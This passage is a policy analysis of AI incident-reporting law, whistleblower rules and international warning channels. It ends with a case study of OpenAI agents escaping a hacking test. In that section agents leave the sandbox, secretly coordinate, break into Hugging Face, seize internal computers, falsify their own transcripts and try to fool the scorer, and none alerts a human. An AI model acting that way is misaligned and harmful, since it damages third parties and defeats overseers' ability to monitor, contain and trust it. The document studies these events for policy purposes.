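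| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting duty starts** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| **Trigger** | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
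| **Deadline** | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| **Content** | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same four items as California | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Under the Code: chain of events, harm, the model's role, the company's response, root cause |
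| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
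| **Onward use** | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other governmental bodies | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other EU authorities; foreign ones under confidentiality agreements |

### What goes into a report

The four items California requires can be reported briefly, since the description only has to be "short and plain". A developer that learns more after filing may amend the report but doesn't have to. Signatories of the European code, by contrast, must send updates while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

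Arnold and Llerena list the questions they would want answered after an AI agent breaks out of a test. A developer could comply with SB 53 without answering any of them. The questions are how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions put the model under strong pressure to succeed, which of the model's usual safeguards the developer had switched off, how the company noticed the escape, how long that took, and whether anything similar had happened before.

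They accept that some details have to wait, because engineers containing an incident shouldn't have to stop to write a long account of it. They propose a brief notice at once and a fuller report later, with powers for officials to investigate when they need more. New York comes closest to this among the three states, since its new office can write rules and may consider requiring more information after an incident. SB 53 gives California's office no general power to expand the report.

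### Summaries of risks inside the company

Large frontier developers must also send California summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois allow a different schedule only if the state agrees to it.

These summaries could be more useful than the incident reports, because they don't depend on something going wrong. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A state could learn from a good summary, for example, that a company had given an unreleased model access to its own training systems.

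The wording "any assessment" is a weakness because a company that assesses less has less to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting duties of this kind can reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them badly. Skipping them entirely carries some legal risk, because developers' safety frameworks must cover internal use. But developers write those frameworks themselves, so they have considerable influence over how often they report to the state and how much they tell it.

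Newsom's recommendations would also make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This would be harder for companies to slant than the other items they report, because it is a single quantity that officials could compare between companies and from quarter to quarter. At first, though, officials would have to rely on each company's own figure.

### Who reads the reports in California

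The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Its cybersecurity center hosts the online portal. Members of the public can also use it to report incidents, but the office is required to review only reports from developers.

Under California's SB 53, the office or the attorney general may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The permitted recipients do not include other AI companies or the businesses that a misbehaving model might attack next. The power to forward also does not cover the summaries of internal risk, which only officials with a specific need to know may read. New York's office can forward both incident reports and risk summaries to other government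 bodies. Arnold and Llerena consider restrictions like California's a mistake, because the summaries are among the most likely places to find information that matters for national security, and states often lack the expertise to act on it.

From 1 January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

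The number of reports California has received so far is not publicly known. A May 2026 copy of the portal's page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains how to file a report but gives no count. Even an official total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies had no serious incidents, that their incidents fell outside the definition, or that they broke the law by not reporting incidents.

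Keeping companies anonymous will also be difficult with so few frontier developers. If the first annual report described a single theft of weights that led to an injury, many readers would already know from the news which company it was. If the office removed enough detail to hide the company's identity, readers would learn little more than that one incident had occurred.

California could stop receiving some reports. The state may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as SB 53, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require it to send California anything. New York allows a similar substitution but requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report at the same time.

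### Whether the recipient can check what it is told

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. For incident reports, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review each report, but the reporting provisions don't give it the power to inspect the model, demand the logs or interview the engineers. It can compare a developer's account with news stories, reports from the public and what employees say. The law penalizes misleading statements, but the penalty helps only once someone suspects that a statement is misleading.

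The office may be gaining some expertise, since Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, now works there. But each report it receives still contains only four items, which limits what even an expert can learn from it.

Officials in Illinois will have a little more to compare from 2028, when large developers there must send the state a redacted copy of their yearly compliance audit. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents the law requires the developer to publish, and must assess the company's internal controls. If an audit described a breakdown in monitoring during a month when the company reported nothing, officials would at least know to ask about it.

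The government bodies best equipped to test models mostly don't receive these reports. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It does so under voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Hatheway doubts the center's independence because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. A federal order in June 2026 provided for more testing before release but kept it voluntary, and no general federal law requires companies to report AI incidents to the center.

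The UK AI Security Institute also relies on companies' cooperation for access, and companies have no legal duty to tell it about incidents.

The EU AI Office both receives serious-incident reports and has the power to investigate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, and to evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can access the model through the same kind of interface that customers use or ask for the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. These powers are new, and their value will depend on whether the office has enough capable people to use them. But a developer that sends it a misleading report has to consider that the office could check the model itself.

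California could move toward federal testing of AI models involved in incidents without passing a new law. The state is already allowed to forward incident reports to the federal government, which could pass them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center could then ask to test the model involved. The developer might refuse, but the state would learn something from the refusal.

### How much companies should have to report

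Pressure to widen the American definition grew after the summer's incidents. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, was asking California to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September Newsom told state agencies to work out how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The November recommendations call for wider reporting but leave the definition to the legislature.

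The argument for a broad reporting trigger is that it gives governments early warning. If companies report only disasters, governments learn little they wouldn't have learned from the news. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. They think theft of a model and loss of control should count even if nobody is harmed.

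Officials could handle the reports from a broad trigger, despite the usual objection that there would be too many, if most were short and they picked out a few for closer study. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a broad trigger brought in 2,000 short reports a year. Reading them at half a day each would take 1,000 working days, or between four and five full-time analysts, which a state the size of California can afford. If every report led to a week's investigation, the office would need about 45 analysts and would probably end up investigating every report badly.

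Some reporting triggers would be too broad. METR found that agents routinely deceive people to finish hard tasks. If developers had to report every such case, a large developer might have to file thousands of reports, and the dangerous cases would be hard to spot among trivial ones, such as an agent lying about finishing a spreadsheet. A trigger based on an observable event, such as an agent entering another organization's systems without permission, would be easier to apply because the company wouldn't have to work out what the model intended.

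A broad trigger can also penalize companies for monitoring their agents closely. Suppose two developers each have 50 reportable incidents a year. One monitors its agents closely and reports 40, while the other barely monitors them and reports five. A politician reading the totals might well investigate the careful company. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and aggregate some reports, which would reduce the embarrassment but also make the reports harder to check. Requiring all developers to meet a minimum monitoring standard would address the problem more directly and make the totals easier to compare.

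### What aviation learned about protecting reporters

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descending toward Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program for reporting near misses, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA began to collect the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA can't punish pilots, and it removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA also waives the penalty for a pilot who broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days, provided the FAA hasn't found that pilot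 in violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes get no such protection. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reports of aviation incidents confidential and protected people who reported from punishment. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 guide by an aviation industry working group, records that the country's air traffic control service received 980 reports in the following year. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Flying had presumably not become three times as dangerous in a year, so most of these near misses had probably been going unreported. The protection can't explain the whole increase, though, because the same law also made reporting compulsory.

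Protecting people who file reports also affects which events they report. An American pilot who has broken a rule gains more from filing a report than one who has only seen something worrying, so rule-breaking is probably overrepresented in the reports. NASA warns against using its report totals to estimate how often events occur.

In Illinois, AI companies must report to the attorney general, who can sue them, which is nearly the opposite of what the FAA did. That is reasonable when someone has died, since aviation doesn't offer immunity for accidents either, but it would be a poor way to collect reports of near misses. Aviation has separate channels for accidents and near misses, while American AI laws require companies to report disasters and have almost no channel for the near misses that precede them.

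A state could add a protected reporting channel run by a body with no power to punish. Companies might abuse it by reporting serious negligence to escape a penalty, but the state might be able to prevent this by copying the limits on the pilots' waiver, which covers only inadvertent violations and excludes repeat offenders. A harder problem is that a pilot can report alone, whereas a company's report usually has to pass through managers and lawyers who may prefer to say nothing.

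### Employees who report without the company

SB 53 protects some employees who report concerns to the government without going through the company's managers and lawyers. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting to the state attorney general or a federal authority, or sign a contract that prevents such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

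Whistleblowers are protected even when nobody has been hurt, so their protection covers some events that companies have no duty to report. For example, if a thief stole the weights of a dangerous model, the company might not have to report the theft, but an employee who reasonably believed that it put the public in danger could tell the attorney general.

If an employee shows in court that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can issue temporary orders while the case continues, and may order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. Every quarter, they must share the complaints with their directors and officers, except any director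 or officer accused in the complaint.

The main limitation of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a salesperson who overhears that the company has hidden an incident probably doesn't. The salesperson would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone for going to the press.

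Illinois has whistleblower protections for employees and puts stronger duties on companies to handle complaints internally, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025, and EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

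Whistleblowers can't replace company reports, because they may see only part of what happened and they risk their careers even with a good legal case. Their main effect may be to make companies more willing to report incidents themselves, since the authorities may find out anyway. If 30 people know about an incident and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one will is about 79%. The 5% is a guess, and in practice colleagues influence one another.

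Newsom's November recommendations would extend California's protections to contractors and former employees. Former employees have less to fear from their old managers, and contractors increasingly do sensitive work inside AI companies. The change might leave out some embedded evaluators. For example, Anthropic neither employs nor pays the METR staff who work there, so whether they counted as contractors would depend on the bill's wording.

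## How governments warn one another about AI incidents

California may forward a company's incident report to the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't cover what happens next if the incident affects another country. Governments have to settle that between themselves. The most prominent attempt is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Each government's official text has one sentence about it.

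### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The idea of an emergency line for AI goes back to 2023, when American and Chinese officials met near San Francisco for their first high-level talks on the technology's dangers. The Los Angeles Times reports that a follow-up in Switzerland the next year went badly. The Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Later in 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

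The talks resumed as part of trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held a first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

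The White House published its account of the summit on 25 September, and China published its own a day later. According to both accounts, the two countries will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the channel seventh of the eight outcomes.

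*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the American and Chinese texts, which differ slightly. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. The American text also uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but didn't adopt it. Since American officials use the two terms interchangeably, the choice of term probably makes no practical difference.

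More importantly, neither text defines an incident, names an office to contact, lists what a warning must contain or sets a deadline. Shared definitions may be politically awkward in Washington. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A common threshold for warnings would be a very modest form of global governance, but both countries would still have to follow it.

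In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the channel was working yet. A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

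Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal limits on AI but hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong report *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026). The next day he announced "joint guardrails" without giving details (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, KJZZ, 2026), so the channel's missing terms were still not supplied.

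The promised dialogue had not yet taken place by 24 November, when Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, described it as due that month. Only one source, the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網, gives the date as 27 November. According to the same report, preparations were being made through the trade consultations.

### The steps a warning has to pass through

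Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a computer system in China. For Beijing to hear about it through the channel and act on it, five things have to happen:

1. The company notices what its agent did.
2. It tells the US government.
3. American officials decide that the event is serious enough to pass on.
4. They notify the right people in Beijing.
5. Beijing understands the message and responds sensibly.

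If each of the five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 33% of the time. If one step never worked, the chain would always fail, however good the other four were. So, as Paul Triolo points out, domestic reporting duties have to come before any threshold for warning the other country.

The second step is the weak one in the United States, where no general federal law requires companies to report AI incidents and state laws cover very little. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the channel would probably focus on incidents that cause grave physical or economic damage. His example is a hospital forced to close by an unintended AI cyberattack. If an American AI agent disabled a hospital's computers in Chengdu for two days, at great expense but without injuring anyone, the incident would meet Chan's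 description. But it would probably not be a critical safety incident under SB 53, so the company could lawfully keep quiet and the US government might have nothing to pass on.

A domestic reporting duty therefore has to cover at least every incident that meets the international threshold, and preferably more, because officials need to see borderline cases to judge them. Triolo suggests a broader trigger than Chan does. He thinks one likely candidate is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country, whether or not it does much damage.

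Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, within an hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most others. But the rule is aimed mainly at operators whose own networks are hit, so a Chinese developer whose AI agent broke into an American hospital's network might not have to report it.

Even without a duty to report, a company may volunteer the information, an intelligence agency may pick it up, or officials may read about it in the news. But these routes depend on goodwill or luck, and they will work worst for the incidents that the company most wants to hide.

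Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the countries' existing AI safety institutions. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng have led the AI talks so far, but trade negotiators are probably not the best people to interpret an AI agent's logs at short notice. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both countries' leaders should hear quickly of any incident that affected nuclear command systems.

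The step governments may most easily neglect is the last one, agreeing on how to respond to a warning. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarized by EconoTimes, that without a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. At a minimum, it would help if the government receiving a warning acknowledged it, checked its own systems, and asked questions before retaliating.

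### The intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal

In one recent case, a company warned the affected government directly instead of going through another government. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of the statistics reporting service for Medicare (Australia's public health insurance scheme). OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. A parliamentary hearing followed in October.

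The warning came 72 to 101 days after the intrusion, depending on the date in June. At least 32 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed, and it took another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australians.

A channel between the US and Australian governments would not have shortened the first delay, because the US government could not have passed on something OpenAI didn't know. It could have shortened the second, but only if American law had required OpenAI to report promptly and American officials had forwarded the report at once. Otherwise, going through the US government would probably have added to the delay. OpenAI also had the logs, so it could answer Australian questions better than a US official relaying the company's account.

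A government could have added a second opinion on OpenAI's account. Australian officials could have asked the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to check it, although OpenAI's cooperation with the center is voluntary. The US government could also have asked whether the same agent had entered other countries' systems, and warned those countries together.

The US–China channel would not have applied, since Australia isn't part of it. But if the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, an American company would have had good reason to hesitate before telling Beijing that it had broken into a government computer, and Chinese officials could reasonably have suspected espionage. A channel between governments is more useful in that case than between allies whose officials and companies already talk freely.

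### Why a government might stay silent or mislead

Even a well-informed government may decide not to send a warning. An incident report reveals what a country's models can do and how badly its companies control them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an unexpectedly capable agent, telling the Americans might lead to tighter restrictions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap.

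The United States has its own reasons not to warn other governments. It leads in AI and wants to keep its lead, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help a rival build a better agent. A warning might also reveal a software flaw that the recipient could exploit before anyone fixed it.

Another danger is that governments could send misleading warnings. A government whose hackers had been caught could claim that an AI agent had acted on its own, and a channel for reporting accidents would make the claim look more respectable. A government might also send a false alarm to find out which intrusions the other side had noticed, or to persuade it to take an important system offline.

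A government that receives a warning can check only part of it. If Washington says that an agent entered a certain server on 14 June from a certain address, Chinese technicians can check the server's records. They can't easily tell whether the intrusion was accidental. The agent's instructions and written reasoning are on the company's computers in another country, and an agent directed by a hacker may leave the same traces as an agent acting on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to falsify logs, according to VOA. If an incident stays inside a laboratory, such as the theft of a model's weights, the recipient may have nothing to check.

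This suggests that the channel is most likely to work when the other side will probably discover the incident anyway and might mistake it for an attack, because a government then has the strongest reason to send an honest warning. That reason is weakest while the incident is still secret.

Political tension could also close the channel when it was needed. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but used it little. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods if it protected sensitive information well. The 2022 suspension suggests that such protection may not be enough, and trade disputes could also disrupt a channel attached to trade talks.

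### What the nuclear convention adds

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the United States and China have both joined, covers most of the questions their AI channel leaves open. Governments wrote it in the months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, fallout on a worker's shoes set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The Soviet government made no public announcement until that evening.

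| | Nuclear convention of 1986 | US–China AI channel, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | "Incidents", undefined; Bessent spoke of serious ones |
| **Who gets the warning** | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | The other government |
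| **Deadline** | "Forthwith" | None; Bessent spoke of prompt warnings |
| **Content** | Time, place and nature of the accident; facility; cause; details of the release; weather; radiation readings; protective measures | Not specified |
| **Contact point** | One in each state, available at all times | Not specified |
| **Follow-up** | Regular updates and prompt answers to questions | Not specified |
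| **Independent evidence** | Radiation detectors in other countries | The victim's own records, if there is a victim and someone looks |

The convention's duty to notify applies before anyone has been hurt, unlike most of the American definition of a critical safety incident. States can still disagree about when it applies, because the convention doesn't set a numerical threshold for how much radiation matters for safety. They don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may do so voluntarily, and the convention has no penalty for failing to notify.

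The detectors make up for some of this. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that nuclear reprocessing can release. Scientists traced the probable source to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant called Mayak. Despite this evidence, Russia denied that there had been an accident there. But other governments knew that something had happened, and they could measure the levels in their own air without Russian help. Those levels were too low to endanger health.

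An AI agent that copies itself to a rented server in a third country gives off no comparable signal. Australia apparently needed OpenAI to tell it about the Medicare intrusion, even though the model had entered an Australian government system. Better intrusion detection would help victims, and neighbouring countries could share what they found, but there is no equivalent yet of the Swedish alarm, which detected an accident in another country without anyone having to look for it.

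### Confidentiality agreements and national institutes

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information, including what companies report to them, with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that adequately protects it. Arnold and Llerena see this as an opportunity for the United States, because the EU AI Office may receive reports about American companies that no American authority gets.

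The article allows sharing but doesn't require it, and the agreements take work to negotiate. The article also refers to regulatory authorities. California's Office of Emergency Services might qualify, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has more of the relevant expertise, isn't a regulator. An agreement would have to specify which American office could receive the information and whether that office could pass it on.

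National AI institutes offer a less formal route. The American and British institutes have tested models together, and since November 2024 they have belonged to an international network whose founding members also include Australia, Japan and the EU, but not China. Arnold and Llerena recommend the UK AI Security Institute as a source of trusted expertise for American policymakers. Specialists who already work together can pass on a technical warning quickly and will understand the ones they receive. But the network mainly compares testing methods, and its members can share only what companies have told them or they have found themselves.

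### What the public learns

Australians learned about the Medicare intrusion, and their parliament could hold a hearing on it. If one government had warned another confidentially, the public might have found out much later. Governments will send fewer warnings if they expect them to become public, and an early announcement could point attackers to a flaw that hasn't been fixed. But confidentiality keeps citizens from knowing whether the warning arrived in time or whether their own government acted on it.

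Neither government has promised to publish anything about warnings sent through the US–China channel. Even commitments the leaders make in person can be hard to confirm. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

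The two governments could publish each year how many warnings each had sent and how long the replies took. This would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker. A count of zero would be ambiguous, as with California's incident reports, but four warnings all answered within a day, for example, would be the first public evidence that the channel worked.

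## One case under all three arrangements: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The channel between Washington and Beijing has no public record yet, but the attack on Hugging Face has a long one. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent attacks a piece of software and retrieves a hidden code to prove it succeeded. Agents left the test environment, reached the internet and, though no human had told them to, broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories.

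Most of these agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public can use. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. A dash means OpenAI describes no reaction at the time.

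| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's reaction at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents wrote an unexpected file to an internal service | — |
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note there, asking other agents for a missing file | — |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and going online |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to the service | A security alert on 27 June; staff advised that the test need not stop |
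| 4 July | The agents' activity made the service fail | Opened a security investigation, rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got back online and set up a new message board | — |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | — |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | Agents gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers | A security alert; staff began stopping the tests |
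| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | Concluded that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted its agents' part publicly | — |
| 29 July | Hugging Face published a technical account | Let METR and Redwood Research begin work at its offices |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff described the message board at the Black Hat security conference | — |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood published their report | Published its own report the same day |

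Hugging Face found and stopped the attack on its own. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes the company's 16 July announcement, which described an "agentic attacker" but didn't name it. OpenAI's staff read about the attack and contacted Hugging Face because they were worried about OpenAI's own data.

The alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

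OpenAI went public quickly, one day after making the connection and eight days after the attack ended, but it was much slower to understand what its agents were doing. Responders to the 27 June alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the internal service as a message board, but the test continued, and the attack began two weeks later. The leaders who handled the failure in early July didn't know about the message board or what it meant, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

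Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as OpenAI missing several warnings and failing to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since the agents that carried it out came from later runs, but it might have led someone senior to ask why the agents were talking to each other.

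### What OpenAI published and what it left out

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. It called one of them a "pre-release model" and didn't mention the events of May and June. A week later it corrected this description, saying the model was a prototype it had never intended to release. The public learned about the message board in August. Some of this delay is normal, because investigations take time and early accounts will contain mistakes.

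Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the technical report doesn't include the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. It also omits code, which Hugging Face's shorter account included, and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. OpenAI reproduced several messages in a companion post, and it may have left out code for security reasons. Its reason for withholding the prompt is less obvious, and it didn't answer Forlini's question about it.

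More importantly, OpenAI's report does not explain why nobody acted sooner, which OpenAI says it is reviewing separately. The report mentions the 27 June alert in the main text but not in the table of key events at the end, which does list the 19 July alert. The timeline in OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also omits the June alert. Someone who read only the two timelines would think OpenAI's staff first noticed trouble in July.

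The companion post does help explain the agents' behavior. Before the incident, ExploitGym's 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of its systems had become more common during training that contributed to the prototype. Admitting this was against OpenAI's interest, and outsiders could hardly have discovered it without the training records.

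### What the outside investigators found

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

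OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and soon about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts.

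The final collection had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators estimated that it captured slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July. Other evaluators could make the same kind of estimate to judge how much a company hasn't shown them. The extra records also changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts.

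About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any exercise, but they wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

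The evidence on motive is good but not precise. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model sorted the agents into these groups, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results carefully.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and most went ahead anyway. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The investigators found that three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them apparently small tests. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the scorer and rarely thought about deceiving people.

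### What this added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI's July announcement said the agents were trying to get solutions to the test. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation on 29 July in its report on Hugging Face's technical account. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records. By 26 August, OpenAI's explanation had moved closer to that of Wijk and colleagues. It still called looking up solutions a primary driver, but added that many agents kept going because they expected the scorer to reject the codes they had. OpenAI says the outside work informed its analysis, so the investigators may have influenced this change.

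Prevention depends on the agents' motive. If they act only to get answers, a company can hide the answers better. If they act to fool whatever checks their work, and some are learning to falsify their transcripts, the company also has to protect the records it would use to catch them.

OpenAI's report covers events the outsiders didn't examine, including the warnings in May, the agents' control of its research computers on 19 July, and the company's response. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and weren't asked to confirm it. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account for most of what happened outside the dates they examined.

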